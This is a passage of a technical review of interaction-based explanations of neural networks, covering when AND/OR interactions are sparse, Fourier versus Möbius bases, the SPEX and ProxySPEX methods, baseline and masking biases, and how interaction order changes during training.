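A simple function shows the gap. Suppose the score is 1 if at least one of nine words is present, and a tenth word has no influence. The average output is 0 with no words, 0.9 with one and 1 with two or more, so all three conditions hold with M = 9 and p = 1. Yet the function has 511 non-zero AND effects, about half of those possible, and all are equally strong. Cancellation doesn't explain this, because effects of the same order have the same sign. The exponent p + δ rises to about 2.1, which allows for this many effects. Qihan Ren and colleagues list high-order OR relationships as an exception, and suggest treating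 each as a single concept and removing it first. But they say such relationships violate the first condition, which is true only if M is smaller than the number of parts in the OR.

The value of p describes how the average output rises as more parts of one input become visible. In the language models, p was between 0.9 and 1.5, but this doesn't show that the number of interactions grows roughly in proportion to the length of the input, or a little faster. The exponent in the bound on that number is p + δ, and an exponent measured from the counts themselves would be a third quantity. Measuring that growth would require inputs with different numbers of parts, but all the sentences tested had ten.

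### A later version with two criteria

Zhang and colleagues drop the limit on the order of interactions and replace the third condition with smoothness. The average output must still rise with the number of visible parts, but now the benefit of adding one more part may change only gradually:

|ū(i+2) − 2ū(i+1) + ū(i)| ≤ C/n

Here C is a constant. They also allow OR interactions, so the nine-word OR above counts as one interaction and not 511. Their bound on the number of salient interactions is

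U = M/(ηε)

In this formula, M is the smallest total that the order sums can have, ignoring their signs, while still reproducing the average outputs to within ε. It is no longer a limit on the order. Dividing by η restores the effects that cancelled out, and dividing by the threshold ε converts the total into a count.

To find typical values of M, they generated 10,000 random sequences of average outputs for each choice of n, C and ε, all of which met both criteria. In each case, 95% of the sequences stayed below a value of M that was small compared with the number of possible effects. This shows that sparsity is normal for such sequences if cancellation is limited. It does not guarantee sparsity for every network that meets the criteria, and real networks may produce the rarer sequences more often than random sampling does.

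They measure η rather than derive it. It averaged 0.376 in language models and 0.247 in image classifiers, and was above 0.1 for 96.6% and 86.9% of the inputs respectively. If the full output is scaled to 1, M cannot be much below 1, because the effects must add up to the output. With ε = 0.02, the best possible bound is then about 130 at the average η for language models, and about 490 at η = 0.1. Both are well below 2,048, so moderate cancellation and smooth averages account for a good deal of sparsity. But measuring η requires calculating all the interactions, and an analyst who has done that can simply count the salient ones. The theory also does not explain why positive and negative effects cancel so little.

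Qihan Ren and colleagues argue that sparsity comes from the task, not the architecture, and arises when the task requires a network to work smoothly on partly hidden inputs. An experiment by Jie Ren and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained networks for tabular data on inputs deliberately altered to cause errors (adversarial training). Fewer interactions accounted for the same share of the output in these networks than in normally trained ones. Language models such as OPT and LLaMA fit the explanation less well, because they learn to predict the next token of intact text. That task does not directly require them to cope with masked words, although the measured values of p suggest that they do.

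### Where sparsity fails

Qihan Ren and colleagues describe random noise in the output as one exception to sparsity, because the noise builds up in the AND effects and makes almost all of them non-zero. They regard this as a reason to remove small irregularities before counting the effects, not as a failure of the theory.

Another exception is a periodic function, such as the sine of the sum of the visible inputs. How badly sparsity fails depends on the size of the inputs. If each visible input equals x and each masked one equals 0, an interaction of order k, meaning one among k inputs, has an effect of at most (2 sin(x/2))^k in size. For x = 0.1, this bound drops tenfold with each additional input, because the sine is almost a straight line near zero, and only the lowest orders matter. For x = π/2, the bound rises by about 41% with each additional input, and strong interactions can appear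 at high orders.

Parity is the clearest failure. Suppose the score is 1 if an odd number of parts are present and 0 if the number is even. A single part then has an AND effect of 1. A pair gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, and a set of three gives 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 0 = 4. In general,

I(S) = (−2)^(|S|−1)

for every non-empty set. With ten parts, all 1,023 non-empty sets therefore have non-zero effects, and the strongest is −512. A threshold of 5% of the strongest effect removes everything below order 6, but 386 interactions remain.

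Qihan Ren and colleagues tested such a task by training a small network to judge whether a sequence of ten digits contains an odd number of 1s. The network classified all 1,000 training sequences correctly, and p was between 9.9 and 19.7, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models. They point out that parity is not a typical classification task, since no local pattern in the input is evidence for either answer.

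### Sparse in one basis, dense in another

Parity is simple to describe, so it seems odd that its explanation needs 1,023 concepts. The difficulty comes from the building blocks. In linear algebra, a *basis* is a set of building blocks from which one can assemble any function of a given kind in exactly one way. AND interactions form one basis, also known as the Möbius basis. The Fourier basis uses parities instead:

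v(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^(number of parts of T present in S), over all sets T

Here F(T) is the coefficient of the parity over T. The ten-part parity function needs only a constant of ½ and one term, with a coefficient of −½ for the set of all ten parts. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the formula that converts Fourier coefficients into AND effects:

I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), over all sets T that contain S

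For parity, the only relevant coefficient is −½, and the formula returns (−2)^(|S|−1), as before. One Fourier term has become 1,023 AND effects.

Conversely, an AND over ten parts is a single interaction, but its Fourier expansion has 1,024 terms, each of size 1/1,024. The table gives the number of non-zero terms for four functions of ten parts.

| Function | AND basis | Fourier basis |
|---|---|---|
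| Sum of the ten parts | 10 | 11 |
| AND of all ten | 1 | 1,024 |
| OR of all ten | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| Parity of all ten | 1,023 | 2 |

Sparsity therefore depends on the basis as well as the network. When a network has few AND interactions, its outputs have a short description in terms of ANDs, which many functions lack. But this does not show that the network itself computes with ANDs, since another basis may describe the same outputs equally briefly. Zhang and colleagues similarly consider AND and OR interactions to be one possible representation, not fully equivalent to what the network models.

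The choice also affects how well the method tolerates noise. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all 2ⁿ outputs, with some signs reversed. With ten parts, independent noise of standard deviation σ in each output becomes σ/32 in each coefficient, but 32σ in the AND effect of the full set. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm of theirs, which exploited sparsity in the Möbius basis, failed in practice because of this amplification. They switched to the Fourier basis, from which AND effects are easy to calculate. This conversion reintroduces some of the amplification, because an error in the Fourier coefficient of a five-part set changes that set's AND effect by 32 times as much.

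### How much of the sparsity does the analyst supply?

Some of the sparsity in the counts comes from choices researchers make before counting, including which parts of the input to analyze. For language models, Zhang and colleagues selected ten meaningful words or phrases from each prompt by hand. For images, they divided an early layer's activations into 25 blocks and used the ten with the highest average activation. The counts therefore describe interactions among ten parts that the researchers expected to matter, and do not carry over to the whole input. If the number of salient interactions grew with the square of the number of parts, 50 among ten words would become 5,000 among a hundred.

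Qihan Ren and colleagues checked one aspect of this choice by dividing images of handwritten digits into regions 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide. Region size made no clear difference to sparsity.

The calculation also tends to produce few interactions, because it minimises the total absolute effect. When Zhang and colleagues search for AND and OR effects together, they have 2,048 effects to adjust but only 1,024 outputs to match. Any function, even one with random outputs, therefore has an optimal solution in which at least half of the effects are exactly zero. So a count of 79 is better compared with 1,024 than with 2,048, and it is still less than 8% of 1,024.

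The allowance for noise can remove further effects, including real ones. Qihan Ren and colleagues let the search adjust each output by up to 4% of the difference between the scores for the full and the masked sentence, then counted only effects above 5% of the strongest one. One control would be to apply the same procedure to the outputs of an untrained network, or to random numbers, and compare the counts.

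Sparsity also depends on the baseline. On 20 inputs from a dataset about television news, Jie Ren and colleagues found fewer strong effects with baselines adjusted for sparsity than with plain averages.

None of these choices could make parity sparse using only AND terms, and 100 effects reproduce the outputs of real networks with an R² of 0.997. The choices make the exact counts unreliable, but they probably don't create all of the sparsity.

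### Longer inputs and a different method

The best independent evidence comes from SPEX (Spectral Explainer), a method from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. It handles inputs with up to about 1,000 parts, without hand-picking ten of them or calculating every masked output. The researchers assume that a few Fourier terms dominate and design the masks to reveal them.

The design borrows from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. Each group of masks combines the Fourier terms into a limited number of sums. If large terms are rare, many of these sums contain only one large term. Kang and colleagues then repeat the measurements with the masks shifted in a known way. This reverses each term's sign in a pattern that depends on the set of parts it involves, so decoding the pattern identifies the set. With their settings, a text of 1,000 words requires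 roughly 40,000 runs of the model, compared with 2^1000 for a complete calculation.

SPEX was tested on film reviews and two question-answering datasets by measuring how well the fitted function predicted a model's output on 10,000 new random masks per input. On long inputs, its predictions were up to about 20% more faithful than those of methods that score each part of the input separately. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-part interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

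This is informative about sparsity because if a model's output depended on millions of Fourier terms of comparable size, the sums would be too mixed to separate and predictions on new masks would be poor. Kang and colleagues also report that only about 10^−100 percent of the coefficients in their fitted functions are non-zero, but this figure is less informative. A text of 400 words has more than 10^120 possible coefficients, so even a billion non-zero ones would be a negligible share. The figure also describes the fitted function, not the language model.

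*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using another regularity. When a set such as {a, b, c} has a large Fourier coefficient, its subsets {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} usually do too. In film reviews and image captions, on average more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one part from a strong term were also among the strong terms. Decision trees learn such nested patterns well, because each branch adds one part to those already considered. ProxySPEX therefore trains many small trees to imitate the model's output on random masks, and reads the Fourier terms from the trees.

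The inputs had between 60 and 512 parts, including image patches as well as words and sentences. Butler and colleagues found that a purely additive fit stopped improving as they added more masks, while ProxySPEX continued to improve and was about 15% to 25% more faithful. This adds to the result for ten parts by showing that the models do more than add up separate words. On reviews and captions, about 200 Fourier terms matched the accuracy of the full collection of trees. That is few for inputs of this length, and it was achieved without searching over baselines or splitting interactions into AND and OR.

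However, the 200 terms match the trees, not necessarily the model. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that trees perform badly on sparse functions without nested patterns, so ProxySPEX would tend to miss interactions that aren't nested.

Both methods can also miss interactions because they rely on random masks. In a text of 400 words, nearly all random masks leave between 180 and 220 words visible, so a good score mostly reflects how the model handles text with about half its words missing. An AND over 20 words is active in only about one random mask in a million, so a fitted function could omit it and still predict the masked outputs almost perfectly, even if it decided the model's answer on the intact text.

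## Do interactions faithfully describe what the network does?

Quanshi Zhang's group argues from two findings that interactions faithfully describe what a network does. The interaction effects add up to the network's output on every masked version of an input, and the 100 strongest do almost as well as the full set. The group infers that AND and OR interactions are the network's "primitive inference patterns". Jie Ren and colleagues had already made a stronger claim in 2023, that interactions which match all 2ⁿ outputs encode the same logic as the network.

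The first finding can't support either conclusion by itself, because it holds for every function, trained or not. The result of one experiment by Jie Ren and colleagues was therefore guaranteed. They added up the effects that various methods assign and measured the mean squared difference between these sums and the network's output over all masked inputs. For a small network trained on census data, the error was 55.6 for Shapley values and less than 10⁻¹¹ for interactions, which is rounding error. Interactions always match every output, but Shapley values usually can't because they provide only one number per part.

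They also ran an experiment that could have failed. They trained two small networks to reproduce functions they had built from known ANDs and ORs, then compared the strongest interactions with the known ones. The overlap was 0.97 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for the Shapley interaction index. So if a network has learned a function made of ANDs and ORs, the method can recover them. The experiment doesn't show whether a network trained on photographs or text has learned such a function.

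### Transfer and consistent direction

Li and Zhang ran experiments to address their own worry that the effects might be only a mathematical transformation. They reasoned that, if so, the interactions that were salient in one photograph would probably not be salient in the next.

To test whether interactions transfer between inputs, they listed the salient interactions in each input of a category and put the most frequent ones into a dictionary. They counted an interaction as salient if its effect was above 10% of the strongest. They then calculated the average share of an input's salient interactions that the dictionary contained. A dictionary of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60–80%. With a 5% threshold, similar coverage took 40 to 150 interactions.

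Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 50 faces from the CelebA dataset and 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, a dataset of 3D objects. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions for the faces and 68.7% for the motorbikes. Both tests used nine parts, which allow 511 AND and 511 OR interactions, so 100 interactions chosen at random would cover about 10%.

But a random choice is a weak baseline. Inputs within a category resemble each other, and a smooth function gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so even an untrained network might have many of the same salient interactions for two different faces. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing any such result with one from a network with random weights, which would be a more informative control here. The researchers also seem to have tested the dictionaries on the same inputs they built them from, which would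 raise the coverage.

Some of the transfer is guaranteed. Li and Zhang also studied networks that judge whether X has won a game of tic-tac-toe, using only boards on which X holds the whole middle row for this test. An AND effect doesn't depend on anything outside its set, so every interaction within the middle row has exactly the same effect on all of these boards.

To test whether an interaction affects the output in the same direction across inputs, Li and Zhang counted the inputs where it has a salient positive effect and those where it has a salient negative one. Consistency is the larger count divided by the sum of the two, so it lies between 0.5 and 1. If an interaction is salient in 20 faces and positive in 17 of them, its consistency is 0.85. If the signs were random, the average consistency over 20 faces would be about 0.59. The networks' average, weighted towards frequent interactions,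 was usually above 0.8. For example, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the score for "motorbike" on all five motorbikes.

A consistent effect can still be an artefact of the formula. The positive AND effect of "boring" and "disappointing" in the earlier film review, for instance, would have the same sign in every such review, so its consistency would be 1. Adding OR interactions solves this particular case, but clues can also overlap partly. Li and Zhang give the language model OPT-1.3B the text "Diabetes is a chronic condition that affects how the body uses and stores", and explain the score for "glucoses":

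| Words | Effect |
|---|---|
| Diabetes | 3.10 |
| body, stores | 3.08 |
| affects, and, stores | 2.62 |
| Diabetes, body, stores | −2.01 |
| how, body, stores | 1.95 |

"Diabetes" and the pair "body, stores" are probably overlapping clues for glucose, and the −2.01 corrects for double counting in the model's score. Taken literally, it would mean that "Diabetes", "body" and "stores" together are evidence against glucose.

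### Three cases in which networks fail

Li and Zhang also trained networks they expected to fail the tests. The interaction effects still add up to the output in all these networks, so the failures show that the tests measure something beyond universal matching.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to predict a device's indoor location from Wi-Fi signal strength, and gave a growing share of the training examples random labels. The network had to memorise these examples because their labels followed no pattern. As the share grew, a dictionary of a given size covered fewer of the salient interactions, and the interactions' direction became less consistent.

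Li and Zhang also added noise to the inputs of the same dataset, replacing each input x with (1 − δ)x + δε, where ε is random noise and δ sets its strength. Transfer and consistency fell again as δ rose. Part of this fall may have little to do with learning, because noisier inputs resemble each other less. The experiment with wrong labels is better evidence, since it changes what the network learns without changing the inputs.

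In the last case, three image classifiers could use colour as a shortcut. They learned to distinguish birds from patches of background, first in ordinary photographs and then in altered ones in which every bird was blue and every background red. Their accuracy rose from about 96% to 100%, but interactions among several parts of the image now made up only a small share of the total effect. Li and Zhang conclude that the networks used colour instead of learning more complex visual concepts.

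This result is useful because accuracy alone would suggest that the second set of networks was better. But "blue" is also a concept, and the interactions don't reveal it, because they identify which parts of an image matter but not which properties of those parts. A network that responds to the shape of a wing and one that responds to its colour could both have a strong effect for "wing". *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes a similar criticism of saliency maps, which show which regions of an image matter to a network's output but not how the network uses them.

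### Masked inputs are unlike the training data

The AND effect of any set smaller than the whole input comes entirely from masked inputs, which most networks are never trained on. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of an image classifier that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. When they cover irrelevant regions with black patches, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They call such systematic shifts *missingness bias* and measure them by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class for intact and masked inputs.

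Such a bias can create interactions. Suppose a network adds up the evidence from three parts of a scan, but its score for "tumour" drops by 1 whenever at least two of the parts are missing. The formula then gives every pair an extra effect of +1 and the set of three an extra effect of −2, although the network treats the evidence from each part independently. If the drop is the same for every scan, these false interactions transfer perfectly and always have the same sign, so they would pass both of Li and Zhang's tests.

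In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that the drop is real, because the network does give these outputs. If masking a word changes the prediction, the masking caused the change. But they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from its data. The data do not determine how the network responds to unfamiliar inputs, so this response depends heavily on accidents such as the random seed.

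Their example is a network that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word leaves a single mask token, which never occurred in training, yet the output for this token affects the explanation of every word. The problem is worse for interactions, because the output for the fully masked input appears in every AND effect, with a plus or minus sign. For an input with ten parts, if a different seed changed this output by 1 and left all others the same, the effects of all 1,023 non-empty sets would each rise or fall by 1.

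Hase and colleagues solve the problem by also training networks on masked inputs. For each training example, they add a copy with 50% to 95% of its words masked and the same label. Accuracy on six datasets fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average, and the networks handled masked text much better. However, this produces a different network, so the method helps someone who is about to train a model and wants to explain it later, but not someone who wants to understand an existing model or its saved checkpoints.

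Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and fit a linear correction to its outputs. When applied to a single score, one correction for all masked inputs can only rescale and shift it, so the false interactions in the example would remain. Fitting a separate correction for each proportion of masked parts reduced the bias further and could remove those interactions. They tested the corrections only with two methods that give each part one importance score, so the effect on interactions is unknown.

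### The baseline can create interactions

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), from Zhang's group, address the problem of unfamiliar inputs in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. They argue that an input can look strange to a person without being unusual for the network. They propose judging a baseline by whether it removes every interaction that involves a masked part without creating new ones.

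They tested this on 20 handwritten digits and 20 small photographs, masking random squares of an 8 × 8 grid. For each masked image, they added up the absolute effects of all interactions, subtracted the total for pure noise, and divided by the total for the intact image (lower is better).

| Baseline | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.42 | 0.73 |
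| Values likely to occur with the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned by the new method | 0.22 | 0.12 |

These results support the objection, at least for the usual baselines. With zero as the baseline for digits, the masked images had even more interaction strength than the intact ones. Li and Zhang also used zero for digits, and they used average values for other images. They divided the images into parts differently, so the ratios may not be exactly the same in their experiments.

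Ren, Zhou and colleagues also show how a wrong baseline splits one interaction into several. For example, the function (p − 2)(q − 3) outputs 1 when p = 3 and q = 4. The right baselines are 2 for p and 3 for q, because setting either input to its baseline makes the product zero. The table compares these baselines with a baseline of 1 for both inputs.

| Set | Effect with baselines 2 and 3 | Effect with baselines 1 and 1 |
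|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| p | 0 | −4 |
| q | 0 | −3 |
| p, q | 1 | 6 |

Each column adds up to 1 and reproduces all four outputs for its own baselines, so universal matching can't show which column is right. In general, m wrong baselines can turn one interaction into as many as 2^m.

The proposed solution is to choose the baselines that produce the fewest salient interactions. In practice, Ren, Zhou and colleagues approximate this by penalising the effects of small sets. On 100 artificial functions with known baselines, the method found the right value for 98–99% of the inputs, whether the search started from 0, 0.5 or 1. On a second collection of functions, it did so for 87–92%.

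Nobody knows the right baseline for a real network, and this rule assumes that the network's logic is simple. If the rule is applied literally to a single input, the best baseline is the input itself, which is absurd because masking then changes nothing and every interaction disappears. Learning one baseline from many varied inputs, or keeping it close to the average, prevents this, but the result then depends partly on those restrictions.

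### The same outputs can come from different computations

Even with perfect baselines, interactions describe only a network's outputs, not how it computes them. Suppose that g is 1 if the word "green" is present and 0 if not, and that h is defined the same way for "hand". One network has a neuron that computes g × h. Another computes (g + h − |g − h|)/2, with one component for the sum and one for the difference. Both networks output 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, so both have the same single AND interaction. But if a researcher disables the difference component of the second network, its score for "green" alone rises from 0 to 0.5. The researcher could not have predicted this change from the interactions alone.

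Rudin argues that a model built to explain another can reproduce its predictions while using completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's predictions, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may depend only on those. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

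Interactions largely avoid the mistake in this example. If race is one of the inputs and the network ignores it, masking race changes nothing, so every interaction that includes race has an effect of zero. ProPublica's model lacked this safeguard because it relied on data in which the inputs vary together. Rudin's suggested name still fits, because interactions summarise a network's predictions on masked inputs. Independent work suggests that they do so well. *Learning to Understand* (2024) reports that a limited number of AND effects can describe a function up to twice as faithfully as the same number of Shapley values or similar scores.

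*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes mechanistic explanations from purely descriptive models. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts and activities that produce a phenomenon, and so shows where someone could intervene to change it. A purely descriptive model only restates the phenomenon in other terms. By this standard, a list of interactions is descriptive, because it predicts what happens when someone masks a word but not when someone changes a neuron.

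Zhang and colleagues suggest that interactions are more fundamental than neurons, citing how well interactions transfer between networks. But a description of outputs should transfer well between networks trained for the same task, because training gives them similar outputs. Transfer is therefore not evidence that interactions are steps in the computation. The survey *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) mentions a method that extracts interactions from intermediate layers. The method could show how far into the network an interaction persists, but not which neurons compute it.

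Studying the inside of a network does not guarantee a single answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits (subsets of a network's components) can reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit can have several interpretations. AND interactions have a unique solution once an analyst has fixed the output, the parts and the baseline, but a Fourier expansion of the same outputs is also unique.

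### People choose and name the parts

In most of their experiments on images and 3D objects, Li and Zhang divided each input into eight to ten hand-annotated parts. For motorbikes, they started from the dataset's labels, then divided the wheels into front and back and the frame into three sections. For birds, they marked the head, neck, throat, wing, tail, leg, belly and breast. They needed the parts to correspond across images to tell whether an interaction between "left eye" and "nose" in one face also occurs in another.

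When people outline and name the input regions, they give the interactions some of their meaning in advance. For example, {left eye, nose} is easy to read as a concept because both regions already have names. The network receives only pixels and may not divide a face in the same way.

As a check, Li and Zhang used software to divide faces into *superpixels*, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels. The interactions were still sparse in two networks, and some of the salient ones covered recognisable areas, such as both eyes or half of the face. So sparsity does not depend on human annotation. The evidence for transfer is weaker here because it consists of examples rather than a measurement of coverage. Superpixels also differ from image to image, so someone still has to decide which ones correspond.

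Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of parts also limits what the match covers. In the face and bird images, Li and Zhang selected only parts of the foreground and averaged each effect over backgrounds ranging from fully masked to fully visible. No interaction can therefore include the branches behind a bird, even if the network partly relies on them to recognise the bird.

### A projection of the network's function

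Li and Zhang say that it is still hard to call interactions an essential explanation of a network. Even an exact match covers only a small part of what the network does. For an input with ten parts, it covers the 1,024 versions in which each part is either fully present or fully masked. The interactions do not determine the network's output when a patch is half as bright or a synonym replaces a word. They also have to be calculated again for each new input.

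In 2023, Zhang and colleagues claimed that interactions encode the same logic as the network. They now make a more modest claim, describing their method as projecting whatever patterns a network has onto the space of AND and OR interactions, and calling the result "not fully equivalent to the true function the ANN models".

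## In what order are interactions learned, and are the late ones overfitted?

Analysts calculate interactions from a network's outputs alone, so they can do it for any checkpoint, including one saved before training begins. Quanshi Zhang's group has used this to track the order of interactions (the number of parts each one involves) during training. The group reports that networks learn low-order interactions first and higher-order ones later, and treats the later ones as a sign of overfitting. This sequence has appeared in many small networks, but the link to overfitting is less certain. Some late interactions come from memorised examples, while others recur in networks trained on different data, and some tasks are impossible without late interactions.

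### Two phases of training

Junpeng Zhang and colleagues first described the sequence in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024). They trained the image classifiers LeNet, AlexNet and three versions of VGG on four datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to bird species. They also trained two small BERT models to judge the sentiment of film reviews, and DGCNN to classify 3D shapes. Each network trained for 512 epochs, or passes through the training data. At a series of epochs, the researchers added up the strength of the salient interactions at each order.

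| Stage | Interactions | Gap between training and test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Mostly middle orders | None yet |
| First phase | Middle and high orders shrink, low orders grow | Stays small |
| Second phase | Higher and higher orders appear | Widens |

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* reports the same pattern for AlexNet, VGG, BERT and DGCNN, using its 3% threshold for salient effects. In 2026, Quanshi Zhang and colleagues also saw the pattern in VGG-16, which they trained for 256 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. They used a 2% threshold and one validation image per category. The pattern holds for several architectures and kinds of data, though all these results come from one group.

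The match with the loss gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because Junpeng Zhang and colleagues used the epoch at which the gap began to grow as the boundary between the phases. They found that the interactions look different before and after that epoch, but they did not date the change in the interactions separately. A stricter test would date the turning point from the interactions alone, for example as the epoch with the lowest average order, and check over many training runs whether the loss gap starts to grow at the same time.

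It is also unclear to what extent the first phase removes interactions. The follow-up paper rescales the strengths at every checkpoint, so its plots show each order's share of the total. The threshold for salience also changes, because it depends on the size of the outputs. Suppose the scores for the intact and masked input differ by 0.1 before training and by 10 some epochs later, so that the threshold rises from 0.003 to 0.3. A meaningless middle-order effect of 0.05 is then salient at first and later vanishes from the plot, even if training has not changed it. The network may therefore still have its early interactions, which are now small relative to its outputs. Its answers are much the same whether or not they remain, since an effect of 0.05 hardly matters to a score of 10.

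### Why an untrained network shows middle orders

The hump at the middle orders needs no explanation in terms of concepts, because random outputs produce one too. Suppose an untrained network's output on each masked version of the input contains independent noise with variance s². The effect of a set of k parts then has variance 2^k·s² and a typical size proportional to 2^(k/2). There are C(n, k) sets of that order. The total strength at order k is therefore proportional to C(n, k)·2^(k/2). For ten parts, this gives:

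| Order k | Number of sets | Typical size of each effect | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 2 | 45 | 2.0 | 90 |
| 3 | 120 | 2.8 | 339 |
| 4 | 210 | 4.0 | 840 |
| 5 | 252 | 5.7 | 1,426 |
| 6 | 210 | 8.0 | 1,680 |
| 7 | 120 | 11.3 | 1,358 |
| 8 | 45 | 16.0 | 720 |
| 9 | 10 | 22.6 | 226 |
| 10 | 1 | 32.0 | 32 |

The total peaks at order 6. Orders 5 to 7 account for about two-thirds of it, while orders 1 and 2 together account for less than 2%. OR effects behave the same way, because their formula also adds and subtracts 2^k outputs.

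Junpeng Zhang and colleagues instead derived the hump by assuming that the effects themselves are random, with the same variance at every order. Only the number of sets then matters, and the peak is at order 5. The follow-up paper uses the variance 2^k·s², which follows from independent noise in the outputs. With ten parts the two versions look similar, but they rest on different assumptions about what an untrained network does.

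Neither is likely to be exactly right. In the image experiments, masking one more patch leaves most of the picture unchanged, so the outputs before and after should be related. If masking a given patch always shifted the score by about the same amount, single-part effects would dominate and there would be no hump. The experiments do show a hump, so untrained networks must respond to masking rather irregularly, at least on the very small scale that the threshold allows before training.

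### Learning as a regression with shrinking noise

To explain the second phase, *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* treats training as a regression problem. For a single input with n parts, universal matching means that the network's output on any masked version is the sum of the effects of the interactions it triggers. Together, the 2ⁿ outputs equal Jw, where w is the vector of effects and J is a matrix of zeros and ones with a row for each masked version and a column for each interaction. An entry is 1 if every part of the interaction is visible in that version.

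Let w* be the effects in the finished network, so that its outputs are y = Jw*. A regression of y on J simply returns w*, which says nothing about earlier epochs. The researchers therefore add noise. They assume that each entry in J is disturbed by random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of 2^k·s² for an interaction of order k, and that s² shrinks as training proceeds. The effects at a given epoch are then the w that minimises the average squared error under that noise:

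(1/2ⁿ)·‖y − Jw‖² + Σ 2^|T|·s²·w(T)², summed over all sets T

The second term appears because the noise in each entry is multiplied by the corresponding effect, so large effects make the output noisier. It acts as a penalty that doubles with every additional part. At the same strength, a pair costs twice as much as a single part, and a set of ten costs 512 times as much. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution

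w = (JᵀJ + 2ⁿ·diag(c))⁻¹ JᵀJ w*

where diag(c) is a table with the variances 2^|T|·s² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Two parts are enough to see how it works. Suppose that in the finished network the constant (the output when both parts are masked) is 0, each part has an effect of 1, and the pair has an effect of 1. The outputs are then 0 with neither part, 1 with either one and 3 with both. Let a be the estimated constant, b the estimated effect of each part, and d that of the pair. With s² = 0.25, the solution has to satisfy three equations:

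5a + 4b + d = 5

2a + 5b + d = 4

a + 2b + 5d = 3

This gives a = 0.51, b = 0.54 and d = 0.28. Repeating the calculation for other noise levels gives the following sequence.

| Noise s² | Constant | Each single effect | Pair effect | Single ÷ pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| 0.025 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

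From top to bottom, the table shows the second phase on a small scale. The single effects are nearly at full strength while the pair still lacks a third of its strength. The constant rises and then falls because it has the smallest penalty, so the regression uses it in place of effects that are still too heavily penalized.

In general, each estimated effect is a weighted combination of the final ones. The paper states that these weights are larger overall for low orders than for high ones, and that the ratio of low-order to high-order weights falls steadily as s² decreases. It confirms this by computing the ratio for different numbers of parts. It describes the first phase as the network moving from its random starting point to the solution for large s². The formula describes only the solution reached at the end of this phase.

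### What the theory assumes

The result depends on a simplifying assumption about the noise. The paper first derives the noise in an interaction's effect, which has variance 2^k·s², and then divides it by w(T) to get the noise on the corresponding entry of J. If that division is kept, the regression multiplies the noise by w(T) again, which cancels the division. The penalty is then constant, and the best solution is w* at every noise level. Higher orders lag behind only because the paper, to simplify the proof, then assumes that the variance of each entry is 2^k·s², whatever the size of the effect. This assumption may be a reasonable description of training, but the noise in the outputs alone would not cause the delay.

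The regression also covers all masked versions of an input, whereas most networks train only on intact inputs. Every interaction is active on an intact input, so the loss depends only on the sum of the interactions and does not directly favor two strong single effects over one strong pair. Any such bias has to come from differences between training examples or from the architecture, and the theory includes neither.

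Noise may not be necessary for simpler interactions to be learned first. In the two-part regression, the first step of gradient descent from zero, without noise, raises each single effect by 4 units for every 3 it adds to the pair. The single effects grow faster because each part is visible in two of the four masked versions, while the pair is complete in only one. An explanation based on how often a pattern is active would resemble the one for the deep linear network, which learns the statistically strongest distinctions first. It would also predict exceptions, since a common, strong interaction among five parts could be learned before a rare, weak one between two.

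The experiments don't show which of these explanations is right. To compare the theory with real networks, the researchers took w* from the salient interactions of the finished network and chose the best-fitting value of s² at each epoch. They report a close match for image, text and 3D networks. The match isn't trivial, because a single adjustable number has to reproduce the shares of ten orders, and the fitted noise does decline over time. But the final distribution and the tendency for high orders to arrive last are both built into the theory. A simpler rule that multiplies each final effect of order k by q^k, with q rising from 0 to 1, would also have both properties. Comparing the two fits would show whether the noise theory explains anything beyond the general trend. The theory also can't forecast a training run, because it needs the finished network to describe earlier epochs.

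### Do higher orders generalise less?

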